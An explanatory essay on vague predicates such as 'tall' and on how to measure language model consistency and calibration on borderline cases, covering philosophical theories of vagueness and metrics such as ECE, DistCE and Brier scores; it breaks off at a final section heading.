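# Consistency and calibration of language model judgements on vague predicates

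## Vague predicates, borderline cases and the answers a model can give

A predicate is vague when it has borderline cases, which are things to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. "Tall", "bald", "heap" and "vehicle" are vague, while "even number" is not. A standard example is a man whose height is 180 cm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that whether to call him tall "has no absolute answer", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry says of a man of the same height that neither analysing the concept nor gathering more evidence would settle the matter.

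Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a verdict on this man if asked. Researchers have no answer key to check it against, but they can still ask whether the model gives the same verdict when they repeat or rephrase the question, and how confident it ought to be. Both questions depend on what a borderline case is, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

### The sorites argument

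The following argument is about 501 men lined up by height, from 200 cm down to 150 cm, each 1 mm shorter than the man before.

1. A man of 200 cm is tall.
2. If a man of 200 cm is tall, so is a man of 199.9 cm.
3. If a man of 199.9 cm is tall, so is a man of 199.8 cm.
4. And so on, one millimetre at a time, down to: if a man of 150.1 cm is tall, so is a man of 150 cm.
5. Therefore a man of 150 cm is tall.

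The argument's starting point is beyond dispute, its conclusion is false, and its only rule of logic takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The premises in between rest on what philosophers call tolerance, the idea that a millimetre is too little to turn a tall man into one who isn't. We can also argue in the other direction, starting with a man of 150 cm who is not tall and adding a millimetre at a time, to conclude that a man of 200 cm is not tall either.

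The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must lie along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. "Tall" and "old" fit these conditions easily, but "vehicle" fits less well because no single measurement determines whether something is a vehicle.

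The obvious response is to deny one of the "if" premises, which in ordinary logic implies that there is some height at which a man is tall while a man 1 mm shorter is not. Hardly anyone believes that "tall" has such a sharp boundary. In an informal version of the paradox, the forced march, a speaker goes along the row and has to classify each man in turn. A researcher who asks a model a yes-or-no question about each man in the series is running a forced march. If the model gets both ends right, it must switch from "yes" to "no" somewhere, and the height where it switches is its threshold.

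### What vagueness is not

"Bat" has two unrelated meanings, and a speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which one she meant. But if she says that by "tall" she means "over 181 cm", she has slightly changed the subject. The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness is disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the many precise meanings ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm") lie very close together. Even if that is right, a clarifying question usually doesn't resolve the vagueness of "tall".

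Vagueness also differs from ignorance of the facts. If the man is on the far side of the street, we may hesitate to call him tall because we can't judge his height, and measuring him would help. Once we know he is 180 cm, the remaining hesitation is about the word "tall". A question that tests a model's use of the word therefore has to state the height. Otherwise we can't distinguish doubt about the height from doubt about whether "tall" applies.

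Whether someone counts as tall also depends on the comparison class. A man of 180 cm is tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman and short for a professional basketball player. Naming the class removes one source of doubt, but borderline cases remain at other heights, since some Frenchmen of the period were borderline tall for their time.

For models, the most important distinction is between vagueness and variable use. In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) describe a speaker who calls a square a "rectangle" half the time and a "rhombus" the other half. That doesn't make either word vague, because a square is a clear case of both. Many language models choose their words partly by chance, so if a model calls a man "tall" in some answers and "not tall" in others, that doesn't show that it treats him as a borderline case, because the variation might just be noise.

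### Four theories of the borderline verdict

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that vague predicates have sharp boundaries. On their view, the way people use the word "tall" fixes an exact height at which tallness begins, but nobody can survey all that use or work out what boundary it sets. Someone who calls a man "tall" when he is just above the boundary is right by luck, since she would have said the same of a man just below it. So "a man of 180 cm is tall" is either true or false, and the honest reply is that one doesn't know which. A probability would also be a sensible reply, as it would be for a card lying face down. Even defenders of the view grant that it sounds implausible, but it lets them keep ordinary logic unchanged.

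Supervaluationists count a sentence containing a vague word as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, called a sharpening, and false only if it is false on every one. Suppose "tall" had just three acceptable sharpenings, starting at 175, 180 and 185 cm. A man whose height is between 180 and 185 cm is tall on the first two and not on the third, so "he is tall" is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap. "He is tall or he is not tall" is still true, because it holds on all three. On this theory, the good answer to whether he is tall is "neither", which a yes-or-no question does not allow.

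Supervaluationism requires a sentence to be true on every sharpening, but other rules are possible. List, Égré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat the sharpenings as voters and compare rules for combining their verdicts. Majority rule would make the man in our example tall. It can also count two sentences as true and their conjunction as false, even though each sharpening is consistent. Letting one privileged sharpening decide gives something like epistemicism. Requiring only one favourable sharpening gives subvaluationism, on which he is both tall and not tall. The paper proves that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five fairly modest conditions, including that whatever follows from true sentences is also true. The problem with majority rule also affects researchers who record a model's most frequent answer to each of several linked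 questions, since those answers can be inconsistent together even if the answers within each run were consistent.

A well-known problem with supervaluationism is that the range of acceptable sharpenings has no clear edge either. If it is unclear whether 174 cm is an acceptable cutoff for "tall", then the line between "tall" and "neither" is unclear too. A model that switched between those two answers at an exact millimetre would have replaced a suspicious boundary between "tall" and "not tall" with an equally suspicious one between "tall" and "neither".

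Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees, from 0 to 1. "A man of 180 cm is tall" might be true to degree 0.5. Some of the premises in the sorites argument then fall just short of full truth, and the small shortfalls add up over the 500 steps. On this view, a good answer is graded, such as "sort of" or a mark out of ten. Degrees of truth combine differently from probabilities. Under the usual rules, a conjunction is as true as its less true half, so "he is tall and he is not tall" also gets 0.5 for this man, whereas its probability would be 0. Critics ask where the numbers come from, and point out that the theory now has a sharp line between every degree and the next.

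Contextualists hold that the boundary moves with context, including what the speakers have just said. Diana Raffman's version predicts that people who switch category partway along a series will tend to keep the new label when they go back, and experiments on speakers have confirmed this. On this view, either "yes" or "no" can be a good answer for the borderline man if it fits the conversation so far. Answers may differ between two fresh conversations without any mistake, but an unprompted reversal within one conversation is harder to excuse. Jason Stanley objects that one can write the sorites so that the word occurs only once ("if that man is tall then that one is too, and if he is, then the next one is…"), which seems to leave no room for its meaning to shift along the way.

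It would be nice if a model's answers could tell us which theory it fits, but a plain curve of "yes" answers won't do that. Émile Borel suggested in 1907 that a smooth S-shaped curve describes such judgements better than a sharp step. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's illustration, the threshold for "tall" varies along a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that a man of height *x* exceeds it is

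P(tall | *x*) = Φ((*x* − 180) / 5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to about 0.16 at 175 cm, 0.50 at 180 cm and 0.84 at 185 cm. An epistemicist can read the curve as uncertainty about a hidden boundary, a contextualist as a boundary on the move, and a degree theorist as rising truth. A supervaluationist can read it as the share of sharpenings on which the man is tall.

### Three ways of reading a model's judgement

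What counts as a model's judgement depends partly on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family with all three kinds, called Base, Instruct and Think.

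*Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to an answer word as its next output. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Is a man of 180 cm tall?" a model gives 0.45 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and 0.40 to everything else. A researcher who counts only "yes" and "no" will report 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 for "yes", which hides the 0.40 that went elsewhere. This is mostly a concern with base models. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned models generally put more of their probability on the relevant answer words than their base versions do.

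*Sampled frequency* is the share of repeated runs that end in a given verdict. If the model answers in one word and the software draws each token in proportion to its probability (a "temperature" of 1), this frequency approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows. Lower temperatures make the most probable verdict more frequent. When the verdicts split almost evenly, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 with 100.

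*Verbalised probability* is a figure that the model gives in its output. Its meaning depends on what the researcher asks for. "How likely is it that he is tall?" makes good sense to an epistemicist and much less to a supervaluationist, whereas "What share of English speakers would call him tall?" has a factual answer on any theory of vagueness.

One might expect the three readings to agree, and there are several reasons why they often don't. Reasoning is the clearest. Call the written working *z*. As *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is then an average over all the working the model might have produced:

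P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) · P(*z* | *x*), summed over *z*.

If half of a model's possible chains of reasoning favour "tall" and half favour "not tall", the sampled frequency will be about 0.5. But the token probability at the end of any one chain will be close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme form of this effect in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had to reason and answer repeatedly on 200 problems, with their earlier answers in view, and the probability of the answer rose to near certainty after one round. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proposes tracking the whole distribution of final answers as the reasoning proceeds, which avoids having to choose a single point at which to measure it.

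Tuning changes token probabilities too. On school mathematics problems, the base version of Google's Gemma4-31B spreads its probability fairly widely across possible first tokens. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version assigns a probability of 0.995 to its most likely first token, yet gets nearly as many problems right when forced to start with a different one. A very high token probability can therefore reflect how the model usually words its answers more than how confident it is in them.

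Even the text before an answer affects its score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took factual answers from five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and scored the same answers in different contexts. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them.

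Models can also describe a distribution that their token probabilities don't match. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models of the GPT-4 generation how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "heads" were far from the stated bias, but the models came much closer when they stated the distribution or wrote out 30 flips in a row. More recent results are better, at least for questions with a factual answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single stated probability from the best models captured over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many of their answers, though weak models did far worse. It is an open question whether this holds for predicates like "tall". *VAQUUM* (2025) tested vision-language models on vague quantity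 words such as "many" and found that how well they matched human judgements depended on the method of evaluation.

Finally, a model's "yes" may not mean what the researcher assumes. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, had eight models judge moral stories in six languages and compared the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply with the sentence that followed. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), because a "yes" to a negative question can express either opinion. More runs would not have helped, since the problem was the rule for interpreting the word.

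### Four kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson et al., 2025) surveys research on the topic and finds no agreed definition of consistency. Four kinds of consistency matter for vague predicates, and a model must do quite different things to satisfy each.

A model should give the same verdict each time it is asked the same question. The flip rate measures how often it doesn't. Suppose a model answers "yes" about the man in our example 90% of the time. Two independent runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, while the chance of at least one disagreement over ten runs is about 65%. Either figure could be called the "flip rate". Novikova and colleagues add that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by making the model produce words it would normally rarely produce.

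A model should give the same verdict on questions that ask the same thing. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) measures inconsistency as the largest gap between the probabilities a model gives to any two paraphrases. With "tall", it is hard to decide what counts as a paraphrase. "Is he tall for a Dutchman?" adds a comparison class, so a model can answer it differently from "Is he tall?" without being inconsistent.

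**Between a sentence and its negation.** If a model says "yes" to "he is tall", it should say "no" to "he is not tall". The same 2023 paper measures failures to do this as |P(A) − (1 − P(not-A))|, which is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1. Some failures come from the question format. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that the opinion, the word "yes" and the option's position normally coincide, so a model biased towards the word can seem to contradict itself. In borderline cases, the measure itself is a deeper problem. A model that gave 0.1 to both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" would score 0.8, a very bad result, but a supervaluationist would say the model was right, since neither sentence is true.

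**Along an ordered scale.** If a man of 180 cm is tall, so is a man of 185 cm in the same comparison class. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* scores such orderings as (1 − ρ) / 2, where ρ is a rank correlation, so a perfect ordering scores 0 and a completely reversed one scores 1. *IDEA* (2026) ran a related check on Qwen-3 models, using 7,680 pairs of situations in which one situation had all the factors favouring an outcome that the other had, plus at least one more. The models' verbal probabilities followed the order in 87.6% of pairs, and the larger models did better. If the context stays fixed, this requirement holds under all four theories, so a violation counts against a model whichever theory of vagueness is correct. A model that said "yes" at every height would never violate the order, so the series also needs clear cases at both ends.

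## What calibration can mean when there is no agreed right answer

We can measure all the kinds of consistency above by comparing a model's answers with one another. To measure calibration, we have to compare the model's confidence with something outside the model, and in borderline cases it is hard to say what that should be.

### Calibration to accuracy

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a model is calibrated to accuracy if it is right 90% of the time when it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9.

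The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence, so that one bin might hold every answer with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. For each bin she finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. She then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|, summed over all bins B.

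Here N is the total number of answers, |B| is the number in bin B, acc(B) is the share of those answers that are correct, and conf(B) is their average confidence. If a model gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right, its ECE is 0. If it gets only 70 right, its ECE is 0.2.

Measuring expected calibration error (ECE) requires an answer key. Where people disagree, researchers commonly count the most popular answer as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that ECE then measures the wrong thing.

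Suppose we ask people about ten borderline men, and for each man 60% say he is tall, so the majority label is always "tall". A model that gives "tall" a probability of 0.6 for each man matches people exactly. Scored against the majority label, it is right all ten times with a confidence of 0.6, so its ECE is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40, which is poor. A model that gives 0.99 for each man has a nearly perfect ECE of 0.01, even though its probability differs from the human share by 0.39.

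Baan and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an oracle, an imaginary classifier that outputs the exact share of human votes for each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 1. But its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree, so it is miscalibrated according to expected calibration error (ECE). Its ECE could improve only if its probabilities moved away from the human vote shares.

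Grading each answer against one randomly chosen person instead of the majority fixes the example, since a model with a confidence of 0.6 would be right 60% of the time. But ECE can still miss errors on individual cases, because it only compares averages over a bin. Suppose 16% of people call a man of 175 cm tall and 84% call a man of 185 cm tall. A model that answers "tall" with a confidence of 0.5 for both men will agree with a random person half the time on average. Its ECE is therefore 0, even though it doesn't distinguish between the men and its confidence is off by 0.34 for each.

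### Measures that use all the votes

Baan and colleagues propose measuring a model's calibration to human judgement one item at a time. They want the model's probabilities for each item to equal the human response distribution, meaning the shares of people who give each verdict. They offer three measures of how far a model falls short.

The strictest is the human distribution calibration error, DistCE. If the model gives answer *c* a probability *f*(*c*) and a share *h*(*c*) of people choose it, then

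DistCE = ½ Σ |*f*(*c*) − *h*(*c*)|, summed over the possible answers.

When the only answers are "yes" and "no", this is the gap between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who say "yes". In the example of the ten men, the gap is 0 for the model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and 0.39 for the one that gives it 0.99.

The human entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the entropy of the model's answers minus the entropy of people's answers. Entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how undecided each is. It is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and highest when the probability is spread evenly. For the model at 0.99, EntCE is about −0.89 bits, negative because the model is more decided than people are. A model that gave "tall" 0.4 would have an EntCE of exactly 0, even though it favours the opposite answer from most people.

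The human ranking calibration score, RankCS, is the share of items on which the model puts the answers in the same order of popularity as people do. With two answers, this is the same as agreeing with the majority, so the model at 0.99 gets the maximum score. A high score is harder to get when "neither" is also an option.

Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, to see how much the choice of measure matters. In this task, annotators read a sentence and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. ChaosNLI contains items on which no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed, with 100 new votes collected on each. One item describes a woman who "crafts a design on a loom" and adds the statement "The woman is sewing." The votes were 35 for correct, 34 for incorrect and 31 for neither. This looks like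 a disagreement about what counts as "sewing", but the task in general concerns what follows from a description, so it only resembles a test of vague predicates.

The model was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that Baan and colleagues trained to classify such items. They also tried temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

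| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle, which matches the human votes by construction, had a worse ECE than a model that got the majority answer wrong on a quarter of the items. Its ECE of 0.25 means that the most popular answer got 75% of the votes on average. The oracle also did worse than that model on a version of ECE that treats each answer category separately.

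Temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) but did little to improve its match with people's judgements. It reduced the number of items on which the model was very far from people's judgements, but also the number on which it matched them almost exactly. On average, the model went from being more decided than people to less decided. These results are a best case for the method, because the researchers chose the temperature using the test items themselves.

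ECE and the match with people can move in opposite directions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained classifiers on top of RoBERTa to label Reddit comments with 28 emotions, and compared the predictions with the votes of three to five annotators. For their own method, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.193 to 0.079 but raised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions and votes from 0.490 to 0.528. This divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones with no overlap. For a group of five simpler classifiers trained on the vote shares, temperature scaling improved both figures. For a single classifier of that kind, it reduced the divergence but made ECE slightly worse. ECE on such a task therefore isn't evidence of how closely a classifier matches people.

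Two more measures are common for yes-or-no labels. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use both. Let *p* be the share of people who say "yes" to an item and *q* the model's figure for it. Then

distributional alignment = the average of |*p* − *q*| over all items;

variance correlation = the correlation between *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) across items.

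A lower distributional alignment score is better, despite the name, and with two possible answers it equals average DistCE. Variance correlation measures whether the model's judgements are most divided on the items where people disagree most. The variance of a single vote is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 at an even split.

Variance correlation can be perfect even when the model is badly wrong. Ni and colleagues point out that a share of 0.2 has the same variance as a share of 0.8. A model that reversed the meaning of "tall", calling short men tall as often as people call them short, would therefore get a perfect correlation. So would a model that gave shares of 0.1 and 0.2 on two items where people gave 0.4 and 0.5, although it would greatly understate how much people disagree.

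But a small average error can also mislead. Suppose the human shares on two items are 0.33 and 0.40. A model that gives 0.40 and 0.33 is off by 0.07 on average, and one that gives 0.15 and 0.40 is off by 0.09. Only the second model correctly identifies the second item as the one that divides people more, which is what matters if the aim is to send contentious cases to a human. Variance correlation is nearly useless on a test containing only borderline cases, though, because shares between one third and two thirds all have variances between 0.22 and 0.25, which leaves little variation to correlate. Ni and colleagues don't compute it on their high-disagreement items.

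### How many votes the measures need

Baan and colleagues call DistCE a proper scoring rule, which means that a model can do no better than to report the true probabilities. This holds if we know the true share of people who give each answer, but not if we have only one vote per item, as in many datasets.

Suppose a share *p* of people would say "yes", and we ask one of them. The vote is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If the model answers *q*, the expected absolute error is

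*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

This is a straight line in *q*, so it is lowest at *q* = 1 if most people say "yes" and at *q* = 0 if most say "no". With *p* = 0.6, a model that answers 0.6 has an expected error of 0.48, while a model that answers 1 has an expected error of 0.40. Averaging absolute errors over single votes therefore favours the overconfident model, just as ECE did. Using a few more votes per item reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. With three votes, the observed share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and the answer with the lowest expected error is ⅔ rather than 0.6.

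The Brier score, which squares the error, doesn't have this problem. Its expected value for a single vote is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on the model, and the rest is 0 only when *q* = *p*. In our example, the model at 0.6 scores 0.24 and the model at 1 scores 0.40, so the model closer to the vote share gets the lower, better score. This only works if we grade against individual votes. Against the majority label, as in Inoshita and Ueno's tests, the model at 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.16 and the one at 0.99 has 0.0001.

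The measured share of people who apply a predicate to an item is an estimate. With *n* votes, its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the true share. At an even split, this is about 0.22 with 5 votes and 0.09 with 30. A model that gave the true share for every evenly split item would still miss the measured share by about 0.07 on average with 30 votes. Adding items makes this average more precise but doesn't lower it. If the model's figure comes from 20 repeated runs, the standard error of the gap between model and people rises from about 0.09 to about 0.14.

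It is sensible to check how well people would do on the same measure. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treated the share for each answer as if it were a model's prediction, and scored these shares against those from the full 100. Both versions of RoBERTa had a long tail of large errors that the human samples lacked, so noise in the votes does not fully explain the models' errors. The comparison slightly favours the human samples, because their 20 votes are also counted in the 100.

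### Matching people and repeating oneself

A model can look reliable because it gives the same verdict every time or because its verdicts split the way people's do. In a borderline case, where people disagree, a model whose verdicts are sampled cannot do both.

Suppose a model says "yes" in a share *p* of its runs, exactly matching the share of people who do. Two independent runs differ if the model says "yes" and then "no", which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or "no" and then "yes", which has the same probability. So the chance that the two runs differ is

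2*p*(1 − *p*).

If a model calls someone "tall" with probability *p*, matching the share of people who do, two independent answers from it will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single answer. This is 48% when *p* = 0.6 and 50% when people are evenly split. If *p* follows the S-shaped curve centred on 180 cm from the earlier illustration, the model would change its verdict about half the time at 180 cm, 27% of the time at 175 or 185 cm, and almost never at 195 cm.

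Making the model more consistent makes its rate of "yes" answers match people's less closely. To keep the flip rate, the chance that two sampled answers differ, below 10%, the model must answer "yes" either more than about 95% of the time or less than about 5%. If 60% of people answer "yes", the model's rate is then at least about 35 percentage points from theirs. A flip rate in a borderline case is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because a rate of 48% could mean that the model is unreliable or that it answers "yes" 60% of the time, as people do.

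The conflict goes away if the model states the share of people who would apply the word. A model that answers "about 60% of people would call him tall" on every run is both consistent and calibrated. It can also answer "yes" whenever someone asks for a plain verdict without contradicting itself, just as a person can hold a view while knowing that many others disagree. Token probabilities can also resolve the conflict. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the software always picks the most probable token, the verdict never changes, while the probability still matches the share of people who would say "yes". This doesn't help with reasoning models, because their written reasoning has usually settled the answer before they produce the answer token.

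People face no such conflict either. Two strangers will disagree about the man 48% of the time even if each of them always gives the same answer. A model that matches the public by sampling has to answer like a different member of the public on each run. That may suit a researcher simulating a survey, but it is an odd thing to want from an assistant when one person asks it the same question twice.

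### What confidence in a borderline case could be

The human share is the right target for a model that is estimating how many people would call the man tall. It is less clearly the right target for a model's confidence that he *is* tall. Philosophers disagree about what such confidence would be, and most of their accounts don't define it by how many people would call him tall.

An epistemicist interprets a model's confidence that a man is tall as ordinary credence about which side of a hidden boundary he is on, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. Calibration to accuracy then makes sense, but nobody can measure it because nobody knows where the boundary lies. The share of people who call the man tall is at best evidence of where it lies. If the boundary is at 179 cm, a man of 180 cm is tall even if only 45% of people say so.

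Hartry Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds epistemicism "beyond belief". He objects that it erases the distinction between questions whose answers we can't reach, such as some about the inside of a black hole, and questions that have no answer. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* makes a related point about a glass that is two-thirds full. Somebody who knew all the relevant facts still wouldn't want to say "yes" or "no" to whether it is "pretty full", so her reluctance can't be due to ignorance. An epistemicist would answer that she doesn't know all the facts, because she doesn't know where the boundary is.

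Another argument concerns how confidence combines. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, imagines two fair coins about to be tossed. We should be 50% confident that coin A will land heads, 50% confident that coin B will land tails, and 25% confident that both will happen. Now suppose coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old. If we half-believe that A is shiny and half-believe that B is old, it seems quite reasonable to half-believe that A is shiny and B is old. An epistemicist has to say that this is a mistake and that we should be only 25% confident. For ten unrelated borderline claims, each half-believed, the epistemicist's figure for the conjunction would be about 0.1%.

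Schiffer (2003) concludes that there are two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief, such as our belief about the result of a coin toss, obeys the laws of probability. Vagueness-related partial belief, such as our belief about whether a borderline case is shiny, comes from being inclined towards both answers rather than from not knowing, and it doesn't obey those laws. In the simplest cases it follows the rules for degrees of truth, so a conjunction gets the lower of its two parts' values.

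MacFarlane likes the idea but shows that those rules give strange results. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, both are borderline cases, and we believe "Tek is tall" to degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" then also gets 0.5. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" can't be true, because Tek is taller, but it gets 0.4, the same as "Tim and Tek are both tall". MacFarlane also constructs a case with uncertainty about the facts as well as vagueness, in which values that should add up to 1 under Schiffer's principles add up to 0.97.

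Nicholas J. J. Smith, a degree theorist, wants a single kind of belief that covers both sources of hesitation. His proposal is that a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth:

degree of belief in S = Σ P(*w*) · (degree to which S is true in *w*), summed over the possible situations *w*.

Suppose you think Don is equally likely to be 178 cm or 184 cm tall, and "tall" is true to degree 0.4 at the lower height and 0.8 at the greater. Your degree of belief that Don is tall should be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If nothing is vague, every degree of truth is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an ordinary probability. If you know Don's height, it gives the degree of truth for that height. Smith argues against having two kinds of belief on the grounds that our beliefs show in how we act. When a dog that may or may not count as dangerous barks at you, you can't both back away slowly and run.

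Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that Smith's formula does not allow people who know the same facts to differ in their degrees of belief. Suppose Bob and Cam can both see exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob is a little more generous with the word "tall" and so more inclined to call him tall. It is natural to say that Bob believes Tek is tall to a higher degree than Cam does, but the formula assigns them the same degree of belief because there is only one degree of truth. This matters for calibration because differences like this help produce split votes. One could treat Smith's formula as an ideal that Bob and Cam both miss. The right answer for a model would then be the degree of truth, which the theory does not require to equal the share of people who say "yes". Keefe thinks belief about borderline cases is too messy for any neat system of degrees, in which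 case there may be no correct number for a model to give.

Field's positive proposal is the most awkward for standard tests. He treats the degree of belief in a sentence as the probability that it is *determinately* true. Suppose you haven't measured a man, and think there is a 30% chance that he is clearly tall, a 20% chance that he is clearly not tall and a 50% chance that he is borderline. You should believe "he is tall" to degree 0.3 and "he is not tall" to degree 0.2. These add up to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is the degree to which you think the matter is indeterminate. You should still believe "he is tall or he is not tall" to degree 1. If you learn that he is 180 cm and are sure that this is borderline, your degrees of belief in "he is tall" and "he is not tall" both drop to 0.

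The paper *Indeterminacy and Triviality* describes a puzzle that makes Field's proposal more attractive. Someone who is certain that Frida is tall, but not certain that Frida is determinately tall, should accept a bet at any odds that Frida is tall. This seems strange if they suspect that Frida is a borderline case. On Field's account this can't happen, because the beliefs that Frida is tall and that Frida is determinately tall always have the same strength.

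Another option is to keep most of probability theory but change the underlying logic. Non-classical probability keeps the rule that the values of A and not-A add up to the value of "A or not-A" plus the value of "A and not-A". In ordinary logic, "A or not-A" always has value 1 and "A and not-A" always has value 0, so the sum is 1. The sum can be less than 1 in a logic with truth-value gaps, where "A or not-A" can fall below 1, and more than 1 in a logic that tolerates contradictions, where "A and not-A" can rise above 0.

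The accounts recommend different numbers for a man whom everyone agrees to be squarely borderline:

| Account | "Tall" | "Not tall" | "Tall and not tall" | "Tall or not tall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicist's credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Schiffer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-classical probability with gaps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

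A researcher who asks only whether the man is tall can't distinguish the epistemicist's account from Schiffer's or Smith's, however many runs she collects, so she also needs to ask about the compound sentences. To penalise a model because its probabilities for "tall" and "not tall" don't add up to 1, she first has to reject Field's account and the non-classical ones.

### The dispute over "Why I'm not a Bayesian"

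In a similar argument outside academic philosophy, Richard Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) criticises Bayesianism, the view that ideal reasoners assign probabilities to propositions and update them on evidence. Ngo objects to the assumption that each proposition is simply true or false. "That is large" can be more or less true, depending on the thing's size, and "there is a shop 500 metres away" can be roughly true but strictly false. Ngo would allow truth-values between true and false. He concedes that the existing logic of such values isn't much use, and that nobody can yet say what makes a claim true to one percentage rather than another.

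The commenter johnswentworth replied that this misdescribes the problem. Words like "large" have several interpretations, and a Bayesian can simply be uncertain which one applies. Ngo's counterexample was a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend never considered whether people who have uploaded their minds to computers count as part of humanity, Ngo argued, there is no fact about what he meant, and so nothing to be uncertain about. Johnswentworth answered that a reasoner can stay uncertain about a variable in her picture of the world even after she knows every physical fact. In a simple statistical model of an ideal gas, for example, knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. Another commenter sided with Ngo, arguing that people also think in vague concepts, so there is often no precise thought behind the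 sentence.

Ngo's best argument starts from the sentence "The Earth is a sphere", which is mostly true. It implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the centre, which is plainly false, since there are mountains. If the 0.8 or 0.9 we might give the first sentence were a probability, the second would have to get at least as much. A Bayesian can reply that we use "sphere" loosely in the first sentence and strictly in deriving the second. That seems right about this example, but a Bayesian who says this concedes that a number given to a vague sentence applies only to the reading someone had in mind when assigning it.

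For calibration, the dispute is about what 0.6 means. If johnswentworth is right, 0.6 can be the probability that "tall", as people use it here, applies to this man, and the share of speakers who call him tall is sensible evidence about whether it does. If Ngo is right, 0.6 is a degree of truth, and there is no frequency it should match.

### Disagreement between people and hesitation within one person

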